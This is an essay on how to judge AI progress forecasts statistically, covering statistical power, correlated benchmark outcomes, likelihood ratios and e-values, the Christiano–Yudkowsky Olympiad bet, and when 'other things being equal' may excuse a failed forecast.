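American presidential forecasts are a useful comparison for AI forecasts because they are numerous and precise but can be checked only once every four years. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how many elections it would take for a skilled forecaster to have a 95% chance of calling more winners than a pundit who tosses a coin. They generously assumed that the forecaster's accuracy never changes, that the pundit knows nothing of the forecast, and that each election is independent of the last.

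| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The 75% row matches the record of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, which had called three of the previous four elections correctly. Guessing by coin flip would get at least three of four right 31% of the time.

Separating good forecasters from each other takes even longer. If the favourite truly has an 89% chance in every election, a forecaster who says 89% needs 2,588 years to be 95% sure of a better Brier score than one who says 85%. Grimmer and colleagues also simulated results state by state, assuming FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was exactly right. Separating that model from The Economist's took 84 years using Brier scores on the states, and more than 4,000 years using average error in predicting electoral votes.

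The statistician Andrew Gelman objected in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* that counting winners throws away most of the evidence. Forecasters also predict the margin, and they did this well enough to know that 1984 and 1996 were not toss-ups. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight added that a coin-tosser wouldn't know that Wyoming votes Republican and Connecticut votes Democratic. He suggested a baseline that is harder to beat, which assumes each state votes as it did in the last election.

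Grimmer, Knox and Westwood answered that although old forecasts may look reasonable in hindsight, it would take 48 years to distinguish a forecaster with 85% accuracy from someone tossing a coin. A pundit who already knew which elections were lopsided would be even harder to beat. The paper itself argues that state results add little, because a polling error in one state usually appears in others.

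Gelman is right that a forecast that comes within a couple of points of the national vote, election after election, is plainly better than a coin flip, and that it doesn't take a century of elections to show this. But he also agrees that accuracy alone will never settle which of several reasonable forecasts is best. The same probably holds for AI. Measuring how far forecasts miss can quickly rule out a theory that predicts no progress, but it will take much longer to separate two theories that both predict rapid progress.

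### Outcomes that move together

The problem with the states can be put into a formula. Suppose there are n outcomes, each with variance v, and every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of their average is v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m independent outcomes has variance v / m. If the two variances are equal, then:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This m is the effective number of outcomes. For 15 outcomes with r = 0.5, it is 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.5) = 15 / 8, or about 1.9. Graders took the same number of predictions, 15, from AI 2027.

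| Outcomes | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.25 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however many outcomes an evaluator collects. At r = 0.5, increasing the number of questions from 15 to 100 adds about a tenth of an independent outcome.

Ignoring correlation can make a p-value far too small. Suppose a forecaster gets 12 of 15 calls right against a baseline of even odds. If the calls are independent, the p-value is 0.018. Now suppose one shared coin toss decides whether each call is right 71% of the time, and a separate toss for that call decides otherwise. Each call still has even odds, but the correlation between any two is 0.5. A forecaster with no skill now has a 42% chance of getting at least 12 right.

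The relevant r is the correlation between hits, measured against the baseline, and it depends on what the forecaster predicts as well as on how the world behaves. If a forecaster predicts faster progress than the trend in all fifteen forecasts, they will mostly succeed or fail together. If the forecaster instead makes eight forecasts that coding scores will beat their trend and seven that mathematics scores will fall short of theirs, a general speed-up makes the eight more likely to succeed and the seven more likely to fail. The success of forecasts about differences between fields therefore depends less on luck about the overall pace.

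Nobody knows r exactly, and some pairs of questions are more closely related than others. Metaculus cites 15 questions asking which countries would confirm a strain of mpox by a certain date. If the virus spread, many would, so the set is worth more than one question but fewer than 15. For groups of logically related questions, Metaculus proposed giving each of N questions a weight of log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1). A group of three then counts as 1.5 questions, and a group of 15 would count as 3.75, which matches the formula above when r is about 0.21. Metaculus concedes that such weights are partly a matter of judgment. Applying them moved one bot, which had answered over 100 questions, from 18th place to 36th.

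### Why AI benchmarks share causes

Developers usually test a new AI model on many benchmarks at once. More computing power, better data or a better algorithm raises most of its scores together, and a delayed release delays all of them. Scores from different companies' models aren't independent either, because the companies buy similar chips and copy one another's methods.

Other analyses also find a single dimension like the one Zhu found, but it explains different shares of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that it explained 75% across 156 language models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that it explained only about half in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Zhu also cites a study of 591 models in which the general factor had a correlation of about 0.6 with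 the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. This suggests that scale is one shared cause, though not the only one.

The same review shows that the number of further factors depends on the rule for counting them. One analysis of 60 models on 44 benchmarks found eight. A coding forecast and a mathematics forecast therefore probably carry some separate information, but how much is uncertain, so it makes sense to try several values of r. The 2025 survey's five benchmarks are equivalent to 3.6 independent outcomes at r = 0.1 and 1.7 at r = 0.5. At either value, the four results above the median are weak evidence that the survey's respondents systematically underestimate progress.

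### Getting more from each outcome

An evaluator who can't get more outcomes can learn more from each one by recording the actual score, which shows how far the result was from the forecast. A yes-or-no question about whether a score passes 80% treats 81% and 99% alike. If errors follow a normal distribution, a test that counts only whether results land above or below the baseline needs about 57% more outcomes than one that also uses how far they land from it.

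The gain is largest when theories disagree sharply about a quantity. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks, could be used for such a test. Suppose that the trend implies a rise of 14 points over the next year, that such projections typically miss by 3 points, and that a rival theory implies a rise of 22. A result above about 19 would reject the trend at the 0.05 level. If the rival theory is right and its errors are also about 3 points, the result will exceed 19 about 85% of the time, so a single outcome gives more than 80% power. But a single outcome would hardly distinguish the trend from a theory that implies a rise of 16 points.

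Combining 41 benchmarks into one index also averages out the quirks of individual tests, but it can't remove the causes they share. Twelve monthly readings of a slowly rising index add little more evidence than one, because they mostly repeat the same outcome.

Intermediate indicators are more promising. A theory that AI will speed up its own development implies a series of earlier events: AI systems complete more research tasks, researchers get more done with the same computing power, and new models then improve faster than before. Each of these events can be checked sooner than the final outcome, and some could fail to happen even if others do. If progress speeds up as forecast while AI does little of the research, the theory was probably right for the wrong reason. But an indicator tests the theory only if the forecaster said beforehand that the theory required it. If the theory is compatible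 with either result, the indicator shouldn't be counted.

### Probabilities that nobody can score

For some claims about AI, no intermediate indicator is close enough to the final outcome to stand in for it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They see three ways to justify such an estimate. The first is to reason from similar past events, as car insurers do, but there are none. The second is to calculate from a trusted model, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes, but nobody has such a model for AI. The third is personal judgment, which a sceptic could accept only if the forecaster had a good record.

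Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on a forecaster's record because it has too little statistical power. If two forecasters both knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a probability below 1%, that forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet they say it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score.

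These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. So the error isn't undetectable in principle, as the essay suggests. But few people have forecast 1,000 rare disasters, and even that record wouldn't show whether skill at forecasting floods carries over to AI.

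Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate for 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such estimates, and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They do not object to forecasts of benchmark scores or economic effects, where a track record can show skill.

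Defenders of forecasting reply that a decision needs some estimate, even one that nobody can score. A government that leaves AI unrestricted is acting as if the risk is below some level, and calling the risk "negligible" only avoids stating the number. One reader of the essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions would probably increase it.

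How much the missing track record matters depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss that the government values at $200 billion. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 0.5%, so it is worth buying at an estimate of 3% but not at 0.38%, and the choice depends on which estimate the government believes. If the precaution costs $100 million, the threshold drops to 0.05% and it is worth buying at either estimate. This method fails if the loss is so large that any probability would justify any cost, a problem that Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager.

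The reply shows that governments can't avoid estimating, but it doesn't make 3% any more trustworthy than 0.38%. Unscored estimates can support a light precaution that makes sense across the whole range, but they are poor grounds for a burdensome restriction that makes sense only at the high end.

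## How can evidence be counted as each outcome arrives?

A likelihood ratio measures the evidence from each outcome as it arrives. It compares two named forecasters, so it needs no minimum number of outcomes. A significance test instead gives one result for a whole batch of outcomes, and AI forecasters seldom have a large enough batch.

### Two forecasters and one outcome

The likelihood ratio is the probability forecaster A gave to what happened divided by the probability forecaster B gave to it, so a ratio above 1 favours A. To combine several outcomes, a grader multiplies their ratios, provided each probability takes the earlier outcomes into account.

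The ratio shows how far to shift an opinion:

new odds = prior odds × ratio

Someone who thinks A's theory is a third as likely as B's has prior odds of 1 to 3. If the outcomes give a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of A, the new odds are 2 to 1 in favour of A. A more sceptical reader who started at 1 to 30 ends at 1 to 5. Both readers multiply their odds by 6, so they agree on how strong the evidence is even though they still disagree about which theory is more likely.

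Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) point out in *E-values as statistical evidence* that a ratio of 6 also means the same thing after five outcomes as after 500. Either way, A gave what happened six times the probability that B did. P-values lack this property. But a ratio only compares the two forecasters. If A gave 2% to what happened and B gave 1%, A wins by two to one, though both did badly.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

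Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, disagreed about how likely it was that an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano later treated Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes.

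The ratio is 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano had called this one "bit" of credit, which is a doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84 = 1.10 in Christiano's favour, about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky stood to gain more than Christiano, but both men thought an AI gold was unlikely, so each could expect to gain only about a twentieth of a bit by his own probability.

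Yudkowsky was less wrong than Christiano, but he had still given an 84% chance that it wouldn't happen. The ratio also depends on whose forecast his is compared with. Against the 2.3% that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament, the ratio for his 16% would be about 7.

Christiano first wrote that, after this result, a reader who had given the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A commenter on the post called that far too strong and proposed a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the advice to a footnote. Each man had thought about the question for a few hours at most, so the bet compared their quick guesses more than their theories.

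The objection is sound. To score a theory, a grader must use the formula with the probability of the outcome given that theory, which may differ from the number one supporter stated. Suppose people who share Yudkowsky's general view would have said 13% on average, and people who share Christiano's would have said 11%. The ratio between the theories would then be about 1.2, even though the ratio between the two men's own probabilities is 2.

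Christiano also said in advance how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, which doubles the odds. He would also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump to AI far beyond human ability, from 30% to perhaps 50%. That multiplies the odds by 2.3, which makes sense only if gold by 2025 was 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that wasn't. That ratio seems high, since he also wrote that the question had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields.

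### When two theories agree about the near term

Yudkowsky and Christiano's real disagreement was about takeoff. Yudkowsky expected roughly business as usual until an abrupt break, while Christiano expected a smoother acceleration, with large economic effects before the most dangerous systems arrived. Until the break, though, both would mostly forecast by extending the same trends.

If two theories assign an outcome the same probability, its ratio is 1, so a reader's odds don't change. If the probabilities are close, the odds change slowly. When one theory implies 60% for every question, the other implies 58%, and the first is right, the combined ratio takes about 3,600 independent outcomes to reach 20 at its average rate of growth. It takes about 16 if the theories imply 80% and 50% and the first is again right.

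Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for other bets and found no clean disagreement that would resolve before "the end of days". Yudkowsky named some events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years. Christiano offered a bet at a 25% chance that growth would exceed 10% for four consecutive years before 2045. But he admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win it before 2045 unless the world was visibly about to end. The AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology camps also had trouble finding disagreements that would resolve early at their 2025 workshop.

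The Olympiad result is therefore weak evidence of who had better intuitions about theorem-proving, and much weaker evidence about takeoff. By 2025, one reader of the post had lost track of which models of AI had led to the disagreement.

### Betting against the baseline

A forecaster's rival can also be a baseline, such as a continued trend. The likelihood ratio then equals the total returned on a $1 bet at the baseline's odds. If the baseline gives an event a 50% chance, a fair bookmaker pays $2 for every $1 staked on the correct side. A bettor who trusts a forecast of 80% puts 80 cents on the event and 20 cents against it, and gets back $1.60 if it happens (a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.5) or $0.40 if it doesn't (0.2 / 0.5).

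If the baseline is right, the bettor holds an average of 0.5 × 1.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 = $1 after the bet, which is no profit. Statisticians call a quantity like this an e-value, meaning that it is never negative and averages at most 1 if the baseline is right. If the bettor reinvests everything in each new bet, the payoffs multiply, and their running product measures the evidence against the baseline so far.

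The total is unlikely to get large by luck. Suppose the bettor quits on reaching $20. No quitting rule can make a fair game profitable on average, so the average final holding is still at most $1. A 6% chance of reaching $20 would alone add 0.06 × $20 = $1.20 to that average, which is too much. The chance of ever reaching $20, however long the betting goes on, is therefore at most 1 in 20, or 5%. This result, Ville's inequality, dates from 1939. It applies to other limits too, so the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%.

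A grader can therefore check the total after every outcome, stop when it looks convincing, or carry on when it doesn't, and the 5% limit still holds. With an ordinary p-value, checking repeatedly can push the error rate above 5%. Suppose someone guesses by tossing coins, and a grader checks for a p-value below 0.05 after 5, 8 and 11 questions. Each check alone would pass the guesser less than 4% of the time, but the chance of passing at least one is 6.3%. If the grader keeps checking for long enough, the guesser is certain to pass eventually. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2022) reports a simulation in which a standard test with a 5% limit wrongly rejected the baseline 12% of the time when the evaluator could stop at any of three early checks.

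The option to collect more data can invalidate a p-value even if no one uses that option. Chugg and colleagues describe a medical trial with 50 patients and a p-value of 0.1. The researchers' boss hears that the result is promising and offers to pay for 30 more patients, then learns the p-value and withdraws the offer. The p-value is still invalid, because a somewhat better result would have led to a larger trial. People who grade AI forecasts often have the same problem, since they rarely decide in advance when a track record is complete.

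*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that betting with likelihood ratios in this way amounts to an older method, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, without Wald's rule for accepting the baseline. A small e-value isn't necessarily evidence for the baseline, since a bettor who never stakes anything keeps $1 whatever happens.

The freedom to stop reduces statistical power. Dividing 1 by an e-value gives a valid p-value, but usually a larger one than an ordinary test would give. E-values also don't protect against picking the luckiest of many forecasters. As *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) explains, the largest of several e-values is not an e-value, although their average is. If 100 forecasters with no skill bet against a correct baseline, up to five of them on average could reach an e-value of 20.

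### Better every time, or better on average?

A likelihood ratio tests whether the baseline's probabilities are right. Graders often want to answer a looser question, such as whether one forecaster scores better than another when neither is exactly right.

Henzi and Ziegel built an e-value for this comparison. Under the Brier score, the better forecast is the one closer to the true probability, so the dividing line is the midpoint between the two forecasts. The midpoint between Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16% is 12%. The bet against "Christiano's forecast was at least as good" therefore pays 0.16 / 0.12 = 1.33 if the bettor trusts Yudkowsky's figure. The evidence that 16% was the better forecast is weaker than the evidence against 8% being exactly right.

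Their test for a series of forecasts starts from the hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as the other every time, given what was known when the forecasts were made. It needs no assumptions about how the outcomes arise. They applied it to ten years of rain forecasts for the airports at Brussels, Frankfurt, London Heathrow and Zurich, using half the data to fit three statistical methods and half to compare them. In one comparison at Brussels, the average Brier scores differed by only 0.001 and an ordinary test of a different hypothesis gave a p-value of 0.07, but the e-value was above 100. An e-value this large is strong evidence, but only that the method with the worse score wasn't at least as good as the other every day.

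Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, test the hypothesis that one forecaster is no better than another on average over time. They give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival on Sundays and much worse on every other day. With enough data, a test would reject the claim that the rival is at least as good every day, even though the rival is better on average. Their method makes no assumptions about how outcomes arise, but it requires a bounded score, so it works directly with the Brier score and must be adapted for the logarithmic score.

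Choe and Ramdas compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The odds did better, with an e-value of 2,979, although the average difference in Brier score was only about 0.0006 to 0.0027. They also reanalysed the airport data. For one pair of methods at Frankfurt, Henzi and Ziegel's e-value was above 100 billion, yet Choe and Ramdas didn't find enough evidence that either method was better on average.

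The claim that usually matters for a theory of AI progress is that it beats the trend on average, since beating it at least once is unimpressive. But small average differences took thousands of days or games to establish, and AI forecasters don't have that many outcomes.

### Forecasts all made on one day

Rain and baseball also suit these methods because forecasters give a new probability for each day or game after seeing the last result, so each probability already takes the earlier outcomes into account. Multiplying ratios depends on this, because the probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first.

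People who publish ten AI forecasts on one day don't say how the second should change if the first comes true. Suppose a baseline gives each of ten events a 50% chance and a forecaster gives each 80%, but all ten depend entirely on whether one new model is good. If it is, multiplying the ten ratios of 80% to 50% gives 1.6¹⁰, or about 110. The correct figure is 1.6, because there was only one independent outcome. If the baseline is right about that outcome, the chance of reaching 20 by multiplying is 50%, not 5%.

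The 5% limit holds as long as the baseline's probabilities take account of earlier outcomes, even if the forecaster's don't. But the comparison can be very unfair to the forecaster unless both sides update. In the example, an updated baseline would give the nine remaining events 100% after the first one happened. A forecaster who stayed at the published 80% would end with 1.6 × 0.8⁹ = 0.21, and so would lose to the baseline even though all ten events happened.

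Economists have a milder version of the problem. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) study monthly forecasts that look up to a year ahead in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*. A forecaster making a twelve-month forecast in February doesn't yet know how January's turned out, so a simple product is invalid. They instead split the forecasts into twelve series, one for each calendar month, multiply within each series and average across them. To allow stopping at any time, one version of the test averages the highest value that each series has reached and requires that average to reach about 135 instead of 20.

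If all the forecasts share one publication date and one deadline, each series contains a single outcome, and the evidence can only be combined by averaging across series. An average of e-values is valid however the outcomes depend on one another, and Chugg and colleagues report that no other general rule improves on averaging. But an average can't exceed the largest value in it, so ten questions that each give a ratio of 1.6 provide no more evidence than one.

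A grader can score related events better if the forecaster and the baseline both state joint probabilities. Suppose the baseline gives two events a 50% chance each and a 40% chance of both happening, while the forecaster gives them 80% each and 72% for both. If both happen, the ratio of the forecaster's probability to the baseline's is 0.72 / 0.40 = 1.8. Multiplying the ratios for each event as if the events were independent would give 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56.

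### One run of six outcomes

Suppose a forecaster answers six independent questions, seeing each outcome before answering the next. The baseline gives even odds every time, and the forecaster always leans towards yes.

| Question | Forecast | Happened? | Ratio | Running e-value | p-value of hits so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Yes | 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 90% | Yes | 1.8 | 2.88 | 0.25 |
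| 3 | 70% | Yes | 1.4 | 4.03 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 80% | No | 0.4 | 1.61 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 60% | Yes | 1.2 | 1.94 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 90% | Yes | 1.8 | 3.48 | 0.11 |

Five hits out of six have a p-value of 0.11, so the forecaster fails the significance criterion. The e-value of 3.48 is also far below 20, but readers can still use it to update their beliefs. Someone who thought the baseline was four times as likely as the forecaster's theory should now consider them almost equally likely, if the theory implies these probabilities.

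The e-value also depends on which forecast failed. It would be 9.3 if the only miss had been the 60% forecast, and 1.5 if the only miss had been one of the 90% forecasts. The p-value is 0.11 in every case.

With six hits out of six, the p-value would be 0.016, a clear pass, but the e-value would be 13.9, short of the 20 needed. A grader who has fixed the number of questions in advance and only wants to know whether the forecaster beat chance should therefore use the ordinary significance test.

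Suppose two more questions arrive, and the forecaster assigns each 80% and gets both right. The e-value rises to 8.9, which is valid even if nobody planned for eight questions. Seven hits out of eight have a p-value of 0.035, but a grader who added the last two questions because the first six fell short can't use that figure.

If the forecaster had instead published all six forecasts on one day, and nobody knew how the outcomes were related, the grader would have to average the six ratios, which gives 1.37 instead of 3.48. The p-value would rise from 0.11 to 0.39 if a shared coin toss like the one described earlier gave the hits a correlation of 0.5.

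## What does an unstated "other things being equal" do to a test, and when may it excuse a failure?

Every method described so far counts a failed forecast against the theory behind it. The forecaster may object that the theory was sound and that something else, such as a war, a new law or a faulty benchmark, caused the failure. This objection is sometimes fair, but if graders always accepted it, no failure would count against a theory. They therefore have to decide which excuses to accept.

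### What a failure refutes

A theory alone doesn't predict any particular event. Suppose someone believes that more computing power makes AI systems more capable, and forecasts that some system will score above 90% on a test by December. The forecaster also assumes that companies will keep buying chips, that the test measures capability, that someone will run the best system on it, and that nothing else will interfere. If no system scores above 90%, either the theory or one of these assumptions is false, but the result doesn't show which. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics, and the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine later extended it to all knowledge.

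The psychologist Paul Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, wrote it as a formula:

T · A₁ · A₂ · Cp · Cn → (O₁ ⊃ O₂)

The dots mean "and". T is the theory, A₁ and A₂ are auxiliary theories (for instance, about the measuring instruments), Cp is the ceteris paribus clause, and Cn is the statement that the researcher set up the experiment as reported. Together they imply that if O₁ happens, O₂ will too. If O₁ happens without O₂, at least one of the five statements on the left is false.

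Meehl's example is an experiment on whether introverts and extraverts under stress differ in their need for company. The researcher tries to make students anxious by telling them they failed an exam, then asks them to make up stories and scores the stories for signs of wanting company. The test relies on two doubtful auxiliary theories, that the bad news causes anxiety and that the stories reveal what people want. The ceteris paribus clause is doubtful too. A weak student may hardly care about the news, while a top student who knows he did better may be angry instead of anxious, and the anger may change his stories.

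"Other things being equal" requires only that nothing else systematically pushes the result the other way. The students can differ, since random differences average out. For AI forecasts, noise in test scores is a small problem compared with a ban on chip sales, which would push the errors in every forecast of rapid progress in the same direction.

Rubin (2025) notes that the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos conceded that causal theories can't be refuted by logic alone. Probability gets further. Suppose that the theory guarantees the outcome if all its conditions hold, and that otherwise the outcome has some baseline probability q. Let b be the probability that all the conditions hold, whether or not the theory is true. If the theory is true, the forecast fails with probability (1 − b)(1 − q). If the theory is false, it fails with probability 1 − q. The likelihood ratio is the first divided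 by the second, so after a failure:

new odds on the theory = prior odds × (1 − b)

After a success, the odds change by a factor of (b + (1 − b)q) / q. The table uses a baseline probability of 30%.

| Probability that all conditions held | A failure multiplies the odds by | A success multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 3.1 |
| 66% | 0.34 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.2 |
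| 0% | 1 | 1 |

If four independent conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 66%, as in the third row. Meehl thought that auxiliary theories in psychology were often nearly as doubtful as the theory under test, which would put many experiments in the lower rows.

Doubt about the conditions reduces the penalty for a failure much more than the credit for a success. As b falls from 99% to 50%, a failure goes from nearly refuting the theory to halving its odds, while the credit for a success falls only from 3.3 to 2.2. A forecaster therefore loses little by relying on conditions that nobody has checked. A grader can correct this by finding out whether the conditions held. If they did, b is close to 1 and the failure counts almost in full. If they didn't, b is 0 and neither a failure nor a success is evidence about the theory.

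### Holding things constant and keeping things out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) uses a distinction drawn by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz to separate two meanings of "other things being equal." A comparative clause holds other factors constant. For example, the claim that drinking more makes a driver more likely to crash, other things being equal, compares cases that differ only in the amount of alcohol. An exclusive clause requires other factors to be absent. The claim that planets move in ellipses, other things being equal, holds only if no strong force besides the sun's gravity acts on the planet. Such a force would spoil the ellipse even if it were constant. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright suggested that such clauses are better read as "other things being right."

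Some claims need both. If demand for a product goes up, its price will rise only if supply stays the same and the government doesn't forbid the increase.

Experimenters can test a comparative claim without knowing what the other factors are, by splitting people into two groups at random and changing one thing for one group. Apart from chance differences, the groups are alike in everything else. The change may still have side effects. For example, a new teaching method can beat an old one just because teachers are excited to try something new. AI developers can run a similar experiment by training two small systems that differ only in computing power. But nobody can do this for a forecast about 2027, because the year will happen only once. So an AI forecast with a date usually relies on an exclusive clause, which assumes, for example, that there will be no war, ban or chip shortage.

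A grader can check an exclusive clause if the forecaster lists what it excludes. The encyclopedia calls such a clause definite. But often nobody can complete the list. For example, birds can fly, other things being equal, but no finite list of injuries, diseases and accidents covers every bird that can't. AI forecasts have the same problem, since nobody can list everything that might delay a new model.

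### "Unless it doesn't"

In 1993 the philosopher Marc Lange argued that a claim with an unfinished list of exceptions is either false or empty. The claim that higher demand raises prices is false as it stands, because panics and natural disasters produce exceptions, and adding an open-ended "other things being equal" makes it empty. Earman and Roberts (1999) write in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* that it then amounts to saying that the "price will increase unless it doesn't". The forecast that AI progress will continue at its present rate unless something slows it down is empty in the same way.

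Lange credited the dilemma to the philosopher Carl Hempel, but Earman and Roberts think this misreads Hempel's 1988 paper. To predict the planets' motions from Newton's laws, an astronomer has to assume that only gravity affects them. This rules out magnetism, friction and, as Hempel added, angelic influences. The astronomer can state the assumption without listing every possible influence, by saying that the total force on each planet equals the force of gravity. This is enough because, in Newton's theory, a planet's acceleration depends only on its mass and the total force on it.

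AI forecasters could borrow this method. Suppose their theory is that progress depends on computing power, data and better algorithms. They can say that the forecast applies if those three inputs grow at certain rates. This condition covers any disturbance that works through the inputs, so they don't need to list wars, laws and shortages. A grader can then check whether the inputs grew at those rates. The method doesn't cover a disturbance that bypasses the inputs, such as an order not to release a finished model.

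Lange answered the dilemma by arguing that experts in a field know which disturbances count, even if they can't list them all. Economists don't mention comets when they discuss prices, because comets hit too rarely to matter for their purposes. Lange contrasted this with someone who claims they can run a four-minute mile but adds a new exception, such as "except on this track", after each failure. Listeners soon realise that the runner hasn't committed to anything.

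Earman and Roberts reply that astrologers also say that only qualified practitioners know when their rules apply. A whole scientific community could quietly change what counts as a disturbance to fit new data, and the only safeguard Earman and Roberts can see is to state what a claim means before testing it. Their objection is even stronger for AI forecasting than for economics, because AI forecasters have no shared training in which disturbances count. One forecaster may regard a new law as outside interference, while another thinks a good forecast should have anticipated it.

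Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a different safeguard in 1995. They compared a ceteris paribus clause to a cheque, because whoever relies on the clause promises to explain every exception by some factor for which there is evidence besides the exception itself. A forecaster who blames a missed target on a secret slowdown at the AI companies breaks that promise if the missed target is the only evidence of a slowdown.

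Earman and Roberts found a counterexample, the claim that all spherical objects conduct electricity, other things being equal. A rubber ball doesn't, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains other facts about the ball. Every exception has an independently supported explanation, so the absurd claim passes the test. Someone could use the same defense for the claim that models released on a Tuesday lead the benchmarks, because whenever one doesn't, there will be a real reason, such as a smaller training budget.

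To excuse a failure, a grader therefore needs both independent evidence of interference and some reason to think that the cause named by the theory produces the outcome when nothing interferes.

A forecaster may also retreat to saying that the theory only describes a tendency. The nineteenth-century economist John Elliot Cairnes defended economics this way, writing that its doctrines describe "what would or what tends to take place". Earman and Roberts object that a tendency can exist without being dominant, so the tendency alone doesn't show what will happen. They regard claims with open-ended clauses as work in progress toward definite claims that scientists can test. Many theories of AI progress also fit that description. Such a theory may help guide research, but a grader can't score it until its supporters say how large a disturbance it can withstand.

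### Two models withdrawn by government order

A 2026 case is an example of a good excuse for a failed forecast. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1 (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026).

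Suppose someone had forecast in January that a model above a certain test score would be available to customers on June 20, and suppose only the two withdrawn models scored that high. The forecast would have failed, even though Anthropic had built both models and offered them until eight days earlier. For 19 days, a model that scored that high had been built but was not available to customers.

A forecaster who blames the export-control order has a strong excuse. The evidence for the order is independent of the forecast, and the order explains other facts, such as why customers lost access. Without the order, the forecast would almost certainly have come true.

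The excuse covers very little, though. It doesn't help with a forecast that was due on May 31 or July 2, or with a score that neither model had reached. Whether it applies also depends on the theory being tested. The order counts as interference for a theory about how quickly companies can build capable systems. But supporters of a theory that governments and other institutions determine how quickly AI reaches the public can't call the order interference, because it is part of what their theory should explain.

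Even a good excuse applies only to the theory, not to the probability the forecaster gave. Someone who gave a 99% chance of the models being available on June 20 was also giving at most a 1% chance that anything, including the government, would prevent it. The US had restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, so government action was conceivable. The bad Brier or logarithmic score should stand, even if the grader decides that the outcome is no evidence against the theory.

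### The excuses experts give

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on world politics and went back to them once the outcomes were known. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes seven defences they offered when their forecasts failed. The examples in the table are AI versions of these defences.

| Defence | AI example | What a grader can do |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions for the forecast didn't hold | "I assumed that spending would keep growing" | Check whether the forecaster stated the condition beforehand |
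| An outside shock intervened | "Export controls blocked the release" | Look for evidence other than the failure |
| It almost happened | "I said 90%, and the best score was 89%" | Record the size of the miss |
| It will happen later | "Give it another year" | Score the original forecast and treat the new date as a new forecast |
| The subject is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast AI" | Give less credit for the forecaster's successes as well |
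| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to warn too early than too late" | Judge the costs of errors separately from accuracy |
| Something improbable happened | "I only said 90%" | Let the score over many forecasts decide |

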